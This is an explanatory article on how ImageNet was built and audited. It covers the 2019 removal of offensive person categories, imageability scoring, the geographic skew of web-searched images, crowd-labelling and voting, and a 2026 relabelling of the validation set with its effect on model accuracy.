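The ImageNet team announced on 17 September 2019 that it would remove about 600,000 pictures of people. The Milan exhibition had opened five days earlier and Roulette was spreading on Twitter that week, so the headline of Ruiz's article attributed the removal to the art project.

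Yang and colleagues date the start of their project to 1 September 2018. In January 2019 they disabled downloads of everything except the contest images, and in August they submitted their paper for peer review. Roulette went online earlier in 2019 but drew wide attention only in September. That publicity may have influenced when the team made its announcement, but it could not have prompted the study. The two groups had also been in contact, since *Excavating AI* thanks Olga Russakovsky, one of the study's authors.

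Outsiders had little way of knowing about the review. The website showed only a notice that it was under maintenance. Chris Dulhanty, a graduate student working with Wong, asked the team for the data, heard nothing back and assumed there was a technical fault.

In the first step of the review, twelve graduate students at Princeton, from four countries of origin, marked each of the 2,832 category names as offensive, sensitive or safe. Slurs and profanities counted as offensive. Sensitive names were those that could hurt if applied wrongly, including names for nationality, religion, politics and sexual orientation, and words with bad connotations such as "thief" and "underling". The students had to read the definitions, because "lightweight" can mean a wrestler or a person of no importance. They were told to ignore whether a photograph could show the category, and to choose the harsher mark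 when in doubt. Every entry on their sheets was marked "offensive" by default, so any name a student skipped would have counted as unsafe.

They flagged 1,593 categories in the person subtree, or 56%. Ruiz reports that 438 of these were flagged as offensive and 1,155 as sensitive. Offensive labels such as slurs therefore made up about 15% of the subtree. Most of the flagged labels were words that are acceptable in conversation, such as "orphan", "Anglo-Saxon" and "Zen Buddhist". But a program that labels someone a "Zen Buddhist" is guessing a stranger's religion from a picture.

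The line between the groups is not very firm. For example, the students' instructions listed "woman" as a sensitive name, while "daughter" and "sister" were classed as safe. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time. They also stress that "safe" refers only to the name, and does not mean that anyone can or should infer from a photograph that the name applies to someone.

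### Rating how easily a word calls up a picture

That left 1,239 categories, including "epidemiologist", "great-niece" and "job candidate". To find those that a photograph could plausibly show, the team used imageability, a measure from psychology of how easily a word calls up a mental picture. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each category's name, synonyms and definition and rated it from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy). The instructions gave "swimmer" as an easy example and "liar" as a hard one.

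The team used twenty test questions with obvious answers, such as "nurse" (5) and "agnostic" (1), to identify careless workers. For each worker, it squared the differences between the given and correct ratings, averaged the squares and took the square root. It discarded all ratings from anyone whose result was 2 or more. A worker who answered 3 every time would be off by 2 on every test question, and so would be excluded.

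The number of ratings varied by category. Once a category had at least four, the team computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all but the latest three. If those three all fell between μ − σ and μ + σ, the team stopped collecting and averaged all the ratings. Otherwise it collected more. Categories needed 8.8 ratings on average.

The rule can end the rating of an ambiguous word after only a few opinions, even though it was meant to gather more of them. Suppose the first two workers disagree as much as possible, giving a category 1 and 5. Then μ is 3 and σ is at least 2, so the permitted range covers the whole scale. Any three further ratings will end the process, and the category will get its final score from only five workers.

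The median score was 2.60. "Hobbyist" scored 1.20, "bookworm" 3.77, "cashier" 4.20 and "rock star" 4.86. The team set the threshold at 4 after reviewing the results, and left other researchers free to change it.

| Person categories in ImageNet-21K | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, imageability below 4 | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe, imageability 4 or more | 158 | 133,697 |
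| Total | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

Only 158 categories, or 5.6%, passed both tests, and they contained 11% of the images. Yang and colleagues recommended deleting the unsafe categories and not training on those with low imageability. They then used 139 of the 158 to study the gender, skin colour and age of the people shown.

Some of the scores are plainly wrong as a guide to what a photograph can show. "Daughter" got a perfect 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, although nothing visible distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. The team had asked the workers about mental images, and someone with a daughter can easily picture her. "Cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70 while "peasant" scored 3.36, probably because few workers knew the word. The team argues that dropping unfamiliar words does no harm, since workers are also more likely to mislabel pictures of them. This is reasonable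 for "cotter", but "daughter" stays on the list.

### How a category nobody can see gets its pictures

Categories that no photograph can show still contained pictures. The team required more agreement among workers for categories that were harder to judge, which should have left these ones empty.

A person from the Bahamas usually looks like a person from many other places. But when ImageNet was built, image search engines relied mostly on captions and tags, and they tended to return the most distinctive pictures for a word. For "Bahamian", these included people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Stock photographs, staged to make an idea recognisable at a glance, pushed the results further towards stereotypes.

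The workers then narrowed the selection again. People tend to answer yes when asked whether a picture contains something. In *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets* (Sharlach, 2020), Kaiyu Yang, the study's lead author, explained that workers given a large set of candidates feel pressed to select some, and tend to select the stereotypical ones. Requiring more agreement probably made this worse by keeping pictures of Bahamians in costume and removing those of Bahamians in everyday clothes. Several strangers can agree that a woman in a festival costume is Bahamian, but they have no reason to agree about a woman in a T-shirt, even if she comes from Nassau.

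An average synset had more than 10,000 candidate images, so a category could still end up with a hundred pictures if workers accepted only one in a hundred.

Categories with high imageability have a milder form of the same problem. Pictures for "mother", which scored 4.3, mostly show women holding children, and those for "beekeeper", which scored 4.6, mostly show people with bees. A search engine would rarely return a picture of a beekeeper at the supermarket, and a worker would have no grounds for accepting it.

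### Are categories with low imageability harder to learn?

A category whose pictures have been reduced to a stereotype might be easy for a classifier to learn, which would make it more dangerous to include. Yang and colleagues tested this on 143 of the 1,239 safe categories, each with at least 1,000 images and no subcategories. They trained a ResNet34, a standard 34-layer network, from scratch on 700 images per category, with another 100 for validation and 200 for testing.

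The network chose the right category for 55.9% of the test images, compared with 0.7% expected from random guessing. Its accuracy was 63.8% on categories with an imageability of 4 or more and 53.0% on the others. The correlation between a category's imageability and its accuracy was weak but unlikely to be due to chance (r = 0.23, p = 0.0048). Imageability accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between categories (r² ≈ 0.05).

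On average, the categories that people found hard to picture were somewhat harder for the network too. The team picked out four examples of the results behind this average.

| Category | Imageability | Accuracy | What the pictures were like |
|---|---|---|---|
| black belt | 4.4 | 92% | similar to one another and unlike the other categories |
| conversational partner | 1.8 | 20.5% | all sorts of people talking |
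| bridegroom | 5.0 | 40% | varied, and easily confused with a second "bridegroom" category |
| ancient | 2.5 | 89% | largely ancient objects, some with no person in them |

The pictures of conversational partners were correctly labelled but had too little in common for the network to learn from. "Bridegroom" was hard to learn because WordNet has one synset for a man who has recently married and another for a man taking part in his own wedding, so the network had to distinguish between two sets of nearly interchangeable pictures.

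WordNet defines "ancient" as a person who lived in ancient times, and no photograph of such a person in life can exist. The search engines returned ancient artefacts, and workers accepted them, sometimes apparently without reading the definition. The artefacts had distinctive colours and shapes that set them apart from the welders and nurses, so the network learned to recognise old objects and labelled 89% of them "ancient". The test images came from the same searches and workers as the training images, so the accuracy figure measures agreement with ImageNet's labels and would be just as high if all those labels were false. A developer who used accuracy to decide which categories to keep would remove "conversational partner" and keep "ancient".

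The experiment probably understates how often this happens. It left out the unsafe categories, and the students' instructions classed nationalities as sensitive, so a category like "Bahamian" should not have been among the 143. It also required at least 1,000 images per category, which excluded categories where workers had agreed on only a few hundred. Those are the categories where strict agreement is most likely to leave a stereotype.

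The three person categories in ImageNet-1K passed both of the team's tests, with scores of 5.0 for scuba diver and bridegroom and 4.6 for baseball player. The contest data therefore did not change when the team removed 2,702 person categories from the full dataset, as ImageNet (2021) announced. Yang and colleagues still doubt whether "bridegroom" belongs in a dataset for visual recognition, because what people picture when they hear the word depends heavily on their culture. They also suggest replacing "basketball player" with a label for what the photograph shows, a person interacting with a basketball.

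## Images found by web search: countries, languages and typical pictures

ImageNet's pictures of dogs, cups and bridegrooms came from the same kind of web search that filled the "Bahamian" category with pictures of people in costume. Search engines returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so searching for a synset's synonyms did not produce enough candidates. If a word from a parent synset also appeared in the category's definition, Deng and colleagues made further queries by adding it to the synonyms. WordNet's definition of a whippet mentions dogs and greyhounds, so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They then translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using versions of WordNet in those languages.

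Adding extra words to the queries helped with ambiguous names. *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* (2018), which describes a later attempt to collect web pictures for the 1,000 challenge categories, reports that searches for "jay" and "boxer" bring up the wrong things and that adding the parent word is enough to fix them. Translating the queries made the pictures more varied. Search engines translated neither the query nor the text around a picture, so a Spanish query mostly found pictures from Spanish pages.

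The countries shown can vary a good deal with the language. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) identified countries from the captions in large web datasets. South America accounted for 26.4% of the Spanish captions that named a place, but only 1.8% of the English ones. Even in Spanish, Europe had the largest share, at 40.9%. The four languages that Deng and colleagues name do not include Hindi, Arabic or any African language. A search in Hindi brings up different pictures from the same search in English.

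The ImageNet team wanted pictures that varied in appearance, position, viewpoint, pose and background, but their procedure did not require pictures from particular countries. To measure variety, they averaged all the pictures in a category into one. Varied pictures average out to a grey blur, which compresses into a smaller file than a sharp image does. By this test, ImageNet was more varied than Caltech101, an older dataset, for animals such as the elephant and the platypus. The test does not measure geographic variety, because a thousand kitchens from one American suburb, photographed from every angle, would also average out to a blur.

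### Uploads, captions and rankings

An ImageNet worker could see a picture only if someone had put it online, the text beside it matched a query, and the search engine ranked it near the top.

The effects of the first two conditions multiply. Suppose two countries hold the same number of weddings. In the first, people post one photograph from each of 20% of the weddings, and 50% of the captions contain a word from the query. In the second, the figures are 2% and 10%. A search engine that ranks pictures without regard to country would return about 50 pictures from the first country for each one from the second (0.20 × 0.50 against 0.02 × 0.10). These numbers are invented, but the differences in uploads can be at least that large.

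Flickr, a photo-sharing website, was one of ImageNet's main sources. *X Marks the Spot* (2026), a study of how to tell where a photograph was taken, finds that Africa accounts for less than 2% of the pictures in each of two large Flickr datasets, although more than a sixth of the world's people live there. Flickr users also often photograph the same places. In one test set from the site, half of the pictures were taken within 81 metres of a picture in one of the two datasets.

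Captions cause other problems. Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023), in *Flickr Africa*, searched Flickr for the name of every African country and checked the coordinates of the results. For "Chad", 55% of the pictures with coordinates came from the United States, 17% from the United Kingdom and only 5% from Chad, probably because Chad is also a man's name. A word can also mean different things in different regions. *REVISE* (2020), which presents a program for finding biases in image datasets, found that Flickr pictures tagged "dish" tended to show food in Eastern Asia, and plates or satellite dishes elsewhere.

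Search engines limited the number of results, so their ranking affected which pictures the team could download. If a query matched 100,000 pictures, the team could download at most the top 1,000. *Learning Deep Visual Object Models From Noisy Web Data* (2017) notes that irrelevant pictures usually begin after the first page of results, so engines were fairly good at putting clear examples first. That saved the workers time, but a clear example of a bridegroom is also likely to be a conventional one. Search companies don't publish their ranking formulas, and the evidence about this step is mostly indirect.

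### Who photographs Africa

Naggita and colleagues compared African countries with richer European countries of similar population. They counted the pictures with coordinates in each country and selected 2,000 of them per country. They then compared each picture's coordinates with the home location on its photographer's Flickr profile.

| Country | Population | Pictures with coordinates | Pictures by foreigners for every 100 by locals |
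|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 8.75 million | 129,518 | 69 |
| Sierra Leone | 8.30 million | 7,303 | 269 |
| Finland | 5.55 million | 119,901 | 51 |
| Central African Republic | 5.60 million | 2,954 | 372 |
| Cyprus | 0.92 million | 77,826 | 51 |
| Djibouti | 0.98 million | 5,179 | 435 |

A fourth pair, Slovenia and Lesotho, followed the same pattern. Across Africa, countries with more people and more internet users had more pictures, but having English as an official language made no measurable difference.

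The figures for who took the pictures are less certain, because an emigrant visiting home counts as a foreigner and profiles can be out of date. When Naggita and colleagues repeated the comparison on all the pictures they had collected, foreigners outnumbered locals in Switzerland too, by 139 to 100. In Sierra Leone the ratio was 429 to 100, so the gap between the two countries remained.

It is also unclear how much the photographer's origin changes the picture. Paid workers examined the 16,000 sampled pictures and found the African and European ones much alike. About 78% of the African pictures and 79% of the European ones showed outdoor scenes, and 90% of each showed public places. This similarity is not what one would expect if visitors to Africa photographed mostly landscapes and wildlife. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* does report, however, that the contest's organisers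 used "African safari" as a query when they wanted scenes with several animals for a separate task. The *REVISE* program compared pictures by locals and tourists in another Flickr collection and found no notable differences, although it used language and tags to guess who was a tourist.

These tests were crude, and a picture of a market stall can count as outdoor and public regardless of what the photographer focused on. The shortage of indoor pictures is easier to interpret. If only about a tenth of the pictures show private places, Switzerland still has thousands of them, while the Central African Republic has a few hundred. An ImageNet search for a stove or a bed would have had very few pictures of homes in the Central African Republic to draw on.

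### Where ImageNet's pictures come from

The best-known figures for ImageNet's geography come from *No Classification without Representation* (2017). Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google used web addresses and associated text to try to find the country of each picture in the autumn 2011 version of ImageNet-21K and in Open Images, a collection of about 9 million pictures released in 2016.

| | ImageNet | Open Images |
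|---|---|---|
| Share of located pictures from the United States | about 45% | more than 32% |
| from China | 1% | 1% |
| from India | 2.1% | 2% |
| Pictures located | fewer than for Open Images, number not given | about 2 million of 9 million |

China and India have more than a third of the world's people, but only about 3% of the ImageNet pictures with a known location come from there. In Open Images, 60% of the pictures with a known location come from six countries in North America and Europe.

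The 45% covers only the pictures that the team located, though people often quote it as if it described all of ImageNet. If the team located a fraction f of the pictures, the American share of the whole collection could be anywhere from 0.45f (no other picture is American) to 0.45f + (1 − f) (all the others are). For Open Images, f was about 2/9. The same value for ImageNet would give a range of 10% to 88%, and the true f was lower, so the range is wider still. The real share is unlikely to be near either end, but the located pictures were not a random sample. If American websites were easier to place than Chinese ones, then 45% is too high.

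Other evidence supports the direction of the skew. *Classification for everyone* (2023) describes a separate attempt to locate ImageNet pictures through Flickr. It located 50,249 pictures in 596 categories before it stopped after two days. Most were again from North America and Europe, though the sample was only about 0.4% of the collection. Pictures of the birds on the challenge list also show American species far more often than chance would predict.

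Newer datasets have a similar skew. Basu and colleagues examined captions for 20 common things, such as houses, roads and wedding dresses, in three large English-language datasets used to train recent models. Of the pictures whose captions named a place, 48% came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and 3.8% came from African countries. A country's total economic output strongly predicted how often it appeared (a rank correlation of 0.82). Here too, most pictures could not be located, because their captions named no place. For kitchens and living rooms, the share was over 80%.

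A country's fair share of pictures depends on the object, since a landlocked country should not supply many beaches. Basu and colleagues therefore compared one of the collections with real-world statistics for eight things, including houses, cars and mountains. On average, 34% of countries had less than two-thirds of the share expected from the statistics, and 32% had more than one and a half times that share. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented. Nobody has made the same comparison for ImageNet, and it would be difficult because few of the pictures have a known location.

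### The bridegroom test

Shankar and colleagues also tested whether the skew affects classifiers. They asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures that matched certain labels and showed a community the workers belonged to. This was difficult for some labels, such as "infielder" (a baseball position). Spot checks suggested that the pictures found for "bridegroom" showed Indian wedding traditions.

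The team ran these pictures through two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet-1K and one on Open Images. For each picture, they recorded the log-likelihood of the label "bridegroom", which is the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to it. With both networks, the pictures from Hyderabad scored much lower than the pictures of bridegrooms in the standard test sets. The ImageNet network often labelled them "chain mail", and it labelled others "academic gown" or "vestment".

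The team made saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture where small changes would most alter the network's answer. In every picture they examined, the map highlighted the man's face, although most of the wrong labels were for things people wear. They had expected the maps to highlight the clothes, because the obvious explanation was that the network was misclassifying embroidery or jewels as metal rings. The network may have learned to associate a certain kind of face with chain mail, but saliency maps show only where a network is sensitive, not why, so the cause of the error remains unexplained.

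The study also presents its results as curves, without giving an error rate or the number of pictures. The Hyderabad pictures show Indian weddings, but they were also collected differently from the ImageNet test pictures. Individual workers found them by searching, while the test pictures had passed the same checks as the training pictures. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to lose accuracy on any newly collected pictures, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with India. Pictures of bridegrooms collected in the same way by workers in, say, Chicago would have shown how much of it.

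A second test partly fills this gap. The team used the same method to collect web pictures from 15 countries for labels such as "bridegroom", "butcher" and "police officer". Pictures of American bridegrooms mostly got high scores, while scores for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan were spread across the whole range. For some other labels, the scores hardly differed between countries. The published comparisons by country use the network trained on Open Images, so they are evidence about web datasets in general and only indirectly about ImageNet.

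Shankar and colleagues also note that their methods of collecting pictures relied at least partly on the kind of program they were testing. The Hyderabad workers used web search, and the team used an image classifier to filter the pictures from the 15 countries. A wedding picture that such programs fail to recognise is less likely to turn up in the results, so the study probably missed some of the hardest pictures and understated the gap.

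### Rebuilding ImageNet from captions

The wedding example above assumed that a search engine was equally likely to return any matching picture. Shirali and Hardt (2025), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, examined what happens when the selection depends on the pictures themselves. They rebuilt ImageNet-1K by selecting images using only their captions, and compared the result with the original.

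They started from LAION-400M, a set of 400 million pictures and accompanying texts from web pages gathered between 2014 and 2021. First they kept every picture whose text contained one of a category's synonyms, which left 21 million. Many of these had the wrong meaning. "Puma" is a synonym in the category "cougar", but as Shirali and Hardt note, on the web it usually refers to the brand. They therefore used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to turn each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and did the same with the category's name and definition. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

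cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Texts with similar meanings have a cosine similarity close to 1, and the researchers kept only pictures with a similarity of at least 0.82. They also removed pictures that matched several categories or had the category's name written in them. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 pictures in 915 of the 1,000 categories.

CLIP also turns pictures into vectors, so Shirali and Hardt could compare pairs of pictures within a category to measure how alike they were. In almost two-thirds of the categories, the LAIONet pictures were significantly less alike than the ImageNet ones. Networks trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet, and accuracy fell most in the categories where the two datasets differed most in variety.

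CLIP's own accuracy differed by only 2 points between the two datasets, which suggests that harder pictures or more wrong labels in LAIONet do not explain the drop in accuracy. However, CLIP had also helped to choose the LAIONet pictures, which weakens this evidence. When the researchers used a different language model to compare the texts, accuracy still fell by 10 to 15 points, so the drop does not depend on using CLIP for that comparison.

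### How looking at a picture narrows a category

Shirali and Hardt's explanation is about what the selection depends on. For pictures x in a category y, the rule for conditional probabilities gives

p(x | selected, y) = p(x | y) × p(selected | x, y) / p(selected | y)

If every picture in the category is equally likely to be selected, the fraction equals one and the selected pictures have the same mix as the originals. Selecting by caption comes close to this, because a caption like "the bridegroom arrives" leaves out most of what the picture shows. A person looking at the picture can react to everything in it, so pictures that look right to that person are more likely to be selected, and their share grows.

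In the wedding example, the search returned 500 pictures from the first country and 10 from the second. Selecting pictures by caption would keep the second country's share at about 2%. Suppose instead that workers accept 90% of the first country's pictures, because the bridegrooms look as expected, and 30% of the second's. That leaves 450 pictures from the first country and 3 from the second, reducing the second country's share to 0.7%.

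Several experiments support the explanation. ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of the ImageNet test set, has three versions that differ in how many workers had to select a picture. On average, 73% of workers had selected each picture in the loosest version and 93% in the strictest. The strictest version was the least varied and the most like ImageNet. The loosest was about as varied as LAIONet, and most networks lost about as much accuracy on it as on LAIONet.

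The researchers also built four new datasets from LAION, each about as large as LAIONet. From one to the next, they relaxed the requirement on the caption and tightened a requirement that the picture itself match the definition. The categories became steadily narrower, and eventually narrower than ImageNet's. Because all four datasets came from LAION, other differences between ImageNet and LAION, such as the age of their pictures and the websites they came from, can't explain this change.

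In another test, they took the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of about a third of ImageNet-1K's pictures and matched each picture to the LAION picture with the most similar text. The matched pictures were significantly more varied than the ImageNet ones in almost 70% of the categories, though the search engines may also have used text that was not recovered.

LAION's makers also selected images partly by content, using CLIP to discard pictures that did not match their text well. By the same reasoning, this should have narrowed LAION's categories, so a set chosen purely by caption would probably differ from ImageNet even more. Shirali and Hardt cannot say how much of ImageNet's narrowness came from the workers and how much from search engines that may have analysed the images, but the ImageNetV2 result shows that strict agreement among workers is enough to produce some of it.

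### What a typical picture is typical of

Given these results, a picture in ImageNet is typical if strangers who were shown a definition readily agreed that the picture fits it. It need not resemble most real examples of the thing, or even most of the pictures that people caption with its name. Half-hidden, badly lit and unusual examples are less likely to be selected, even when the label would be correct.

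Shirali and Hardt did not measure culture or sort the pictures by country, however. A LAIONet category can be more varied because it includes product photographs, drawings or odd angles, even if every picture comes from the United States. Workers may reject unfamiliar weddings more often than familiar ones, which would fit Shirali and Hardt's explanation, but they did not test this.

Their advice to select pictures by caption would also leave much of the geographic skew in place, because it would not add photographs that nobody uploaded or that have captions in other languages. Re-LAION, a cleaned-up relative of the dataset they used, is one of the three English collections in which the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada dominate.

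Having more pictures from a country does not guarantee more variety. Basu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.54, between how often a country appears in Re-LAION and how varied its pictures are. Norway appears more often than Mexico, but its pictures are less varied and mostly show mountains, scenic views and bridges.

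## How the images were labelled and what one label per image hides

Mechanical Turk workers checked the candidate images for one category per task. They saw the category's definition, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of candidates, and they marked every picture that contained the object. Deng and colleagues encouraged workers to accept pictures with clutter, several objects or a partly hidden target, because they wanted variety. Workers did not name what they saw, and they did not see the list of other categories.

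*crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* (Li, 2010) shows an early version of the labelling page, with the instruction "Click on the good images." Li, one of the project's leaders, found that some workers skipped the definitions, so the team added a short quiz about them. Li's examples of hard cases include "keyboard", which in one WordNet sense is a board with hooks for hanging keys.

The team kept the question simple because the job was so large. Li assumed 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate images each, and three people checking every image at two images per second. One person would need 600 million seconds, or about 19 years without a break. Thousands of workers did the checking in parallel, and the collection grew from nothing in July 2008 to 3 million images that December and 11 million by April 2010.

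### How many votes a picture needed

Workers made mistakes and disagreed with one another, particularly about narrow categories. Deng and colleagues therefore let the number of votes vary:

1. For each category, they took a random sample of the candidates and had at least ten workers vote on each one.
2. From these votes they built a table giving the probability that a picture is good after any combination of yes and no votes.
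3. For each remaining candidate, they collected votes until the probability in the table reached a fixed threshold.

Part of the table for two categories looks like this.

| Votes so far | Probability that the picture is good: "cat" | "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

If the threshold were 0.95 (an invented figure), two yes votes would be enough for a cat, while a Burmese cat would need more than three.

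Deng and colleagues don't describe any outside check on the sample in the first step, so a "good" picture was presumably one that most of the ten or more workers accepted. In that case, a probability of 0.97 means other workers would very likely accept the picture too, though they could all be wrong.

The team had an independent group check pictures from 80 categories, and the group judged 99.7% of them correct. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that the contest organisers examined 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors, which is also an accuracy of 99.7%.

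### Leading questions and main objects

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) repeated the workers' task with more than one label per image. They took 10,000 validation images, ten from each category, and combined each image's recorded label with the guesses of ten classifiers, which gave about 14 possible labels per image. They then showed workers grids of 48 images, with nine workers per grid, and asked which images contained, for example, a Lhasa apso (a long-haired dog from Tibet).

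For nearly 40% of the images, workers selected another label at least as often as the recorded one. Even when they saw only one object in a picture, they often accepted as many as ten labels for it. Tsipras and colleagues call the question of whether an image shows a given label "somewhat leading". A worker who sees a small, shaggy dog is inclined to accept the suggested breed, not knowing that ImageNet-1K contains two dozen breeds of terrier. Because the alternative labels came from classifiers, workers were more likely to accept them than random wrong labels. When the team showed workers the best candidates side by side and asked them to choose, the workers selected far fewer labels, so much of the confusion came from asking about one label at a time.

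Since workers could reject a label but not replace it, the search query determined how a picture was labelled. Volkov and colleagues give the example of a photograph labelled "computer mouse" that also shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone, a T-shirt and objects from three other categories. If the same photograph had turned up in a search for "desk", workers could have confirmed that label just as correctly.

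Tsipras and colleagues also asked workers to pick out the main object. Of the 10,000 images, 2,156 contained objects from at least two categories, and in 650 of these most workers chose a main object other than the one named by the ImageNet label. Pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a soldier whose uniform is more prominent, and "military uniform" is also a category. Classifiers still tend to predict "pickelhaube" for these pictures, probably because they have learned how ImageNet labels such soldiers. This improves their score but is of little use for anything else.

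Some labels were impossible to separate. ImageNet's list has both "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit", and the Wikipedia links given to workers for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer" overlapped. On the worst pairs, no tested classifier did much better than chance at telling the two categories apart.

### The 2026 relabelling

Volkov and colleagues, at the Czech Technical University in Prague, relabelled all 50,000 validation images and reversed the original order of work. Their seven annotators first looked through the pictures in a category, then wrote a definition to fit them, and then labelled individual images. They worked on groups of related categories so that they saw easily confused ones together. In each picture they drew boxes around the objects that stood out at first sight and gave each box every label that applied. Two computer vision models supplied suggestions.

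The annotators first tried to mark every visible object. They gave this up because some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and the number of labels depended on how hard each person looked.

| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid label, same as the recorded one | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One valid label, different from the recorded one | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid labels, including the recorded one | 15,279 | 30.6% |
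| Several valid labels, but not the recorded one | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No valid label | 1,886 | 3.8% |

Volkov and colleagues report that about 12% of the recorded labels are wrong. The second, fourth and fifth rows add up to 6,036 images, which matches that figure, so the 12% appears to include the 3.8% with no valid label. Another 33.3%, or 16,666 images, have several valid labels, and for most of those the recorded label is correct but incomplete. Earlier relabelling projects, which mostly covered part of the validation set, had found several valid labels in 11.0% to 21.6% of images. In the same group's trial run on 625 categories, reported in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), about 5% of the images had no valid label.

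The contest organisers found five errors in 1,500 images, but an error rate of 12% would mean about 180. They had divided one pool of pictures at random into validation and test images, so the two sets should be about equally accurate. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the organisers, like the workers, started from the recorded label and asked whether it fitted. One picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical American snake. A non-specialist asked whether it was a horned viper would have had no reason to object. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the mistake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

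The 12% is an estimate that depends on definitions the annotators had adapted to the pictures. WordNet defines "ear" as a spike of grain, for instance, but the category mostly contains corn, and the annotators preferred changing a definition to discarding pictures. Holding every picture to WordNet's wording would presumably produce a higher figure. The annotators also made mistakes. In a trial on difficult pictures for which the language model GPT-4o gave a different answer, they accepted its answer or added it to their own about half the time. A second round of checking is under way, and the team expects it to lead to only minor changes. The overall rate is also close to the 12.3% that wildlife experts found for wild animals.

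### Effects on measured accuracy

The 6,036 wrong labels outnumber the 200 images that separated LiAuto-MindViT from its closest rival by about thirty to one. They affect some models more than others. Volkov and colleagues scored ten models against both sets of labels, leaving out the images with no valid label. Five of the results are below.

| Model | How it learned | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels | Gain in points |
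|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | supervised, with ImageNet labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 |
| EfficientNetV2 | supervised, with ImageNet labels | 87.07% | 88.23% | 1.16 |
| SigLIP | from pictures and captions | 84.87% | 87.86% | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | language model that accepts images | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | language model that accepts images | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 |

The new scoring is more lenient because it accepts any valid label for an object in the picture. All ten models scored higher, but the supervised ones gained least, between 0.05 and 1.2 points, while the three language models gained between 5.1 and 6.1. EVA-02 still leads GPT-5.4, but by 13.7 points instead of 18.8.

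EVA-02 gained almost nothing because it had been getting credit for wrong answers. The published percentages make it possible to work out roughly how many:

- EVA-02 gave the recorded label for about 43,940 images.
- On images whose recorded label is valid, it gave about 42,570 correct answers of any kind.
- So it must have matched a wrong recorded label at least 1,370 times.

In 4,150 images, the recorded label is wrong but at least one other label is valid. EVA-02 gave the same wrong label for at least a third of these images. It named a valid object in 34% of them, and GPT-5.4 did so in 44%.

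A network cannot predict random mistakes in labels it was not trained on. EVA-02 may have learned the mistakes from training images mislabelled by the same kind of process, or it may confuse the same look-alikes that people do. In either case, many of the errors follow a pattern.

Test sets built from difficult pictures can also contain many wrong labels, because a model that correctly identifies a mislabelled picture is marked wrong, which makes the picture seem difficult. One such set, ImageNet-Hard, has 10,980 images, half of them from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of ImageNet-Hard's labels are wrong, or 44% after allowing for errors that the study's judges missed.

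### What majority voting can correct

Whether more votes improve a label depends on why workers get it wrong. Some errors are random, as when a tired worker clicks the wrong square. Others come from a definition that workers read in different ways. A third kind comes from an assumption most workers share, for example about what a bridegroom wears.

Suppose each of n workers independently gives the wrong answer with probability q. If n is odd, the majority is wrong with probability

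P = sum over k > n/2 of C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k workers out of n. The values of q below are invented.

| Reason for the error | One worker | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips (q = 0.2) | 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Definition with two equally common readings (q = 0.5) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shared assumption (q = 0.8) | 80% | 94.2% | 99.6% |

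Voting nearly eliminates random slips. When workers are evenly split over what a category name means, voting doesn't help, and the category ends up with a mixture of images. "Tiger cat", for example, contains striped house cats, tigers and oncillas, which are small South American wild cats. When most workers share a mistaken assumption, voting makes the result worse because it discards the minority's correct answers. ImageNet's rule of collecting votes until the workers clearly agreed has the same weakness.

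People can share an assumption across cultures. Most people anywhere would believe the sidewinder was a horned viper if told so. Volkov and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, for narrow categories, one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels.

### Where the labellers came from

Cultural assumptions would matter most if the workers came from only a few countries. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, report 49,000 workers from 167 countries between 2007 and 2010, but do not say how many came from each country. The best available evidence on this comes from surveys of Mechanical Turk as a whole.

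Until shortly before 2010, Amazon paid cash only to Mechanical Turk workers with an American bank account and gave everyone else gift cards. *Demographics of Mechanical Turk*, by Ipeirotis, reports that Americans then typically made up 70% to 80% of the workers. After Amazon began paying Indian workers in rupees, Ipeirotis surveyed 1,000 workers in February 2010 and found that 46.8% were in the United States, 34% in India and 19.2% elsewhere. *Who are the Crowdworkers?* (Ross, Irani and colleagues, 2010) puts India's share at 5% in November 2008 and 36% a year later. The article *ethics and tactics* puts it at 46% in February 2010, well above Ipeirotis's 34% for the same month, so these numbers are rough.

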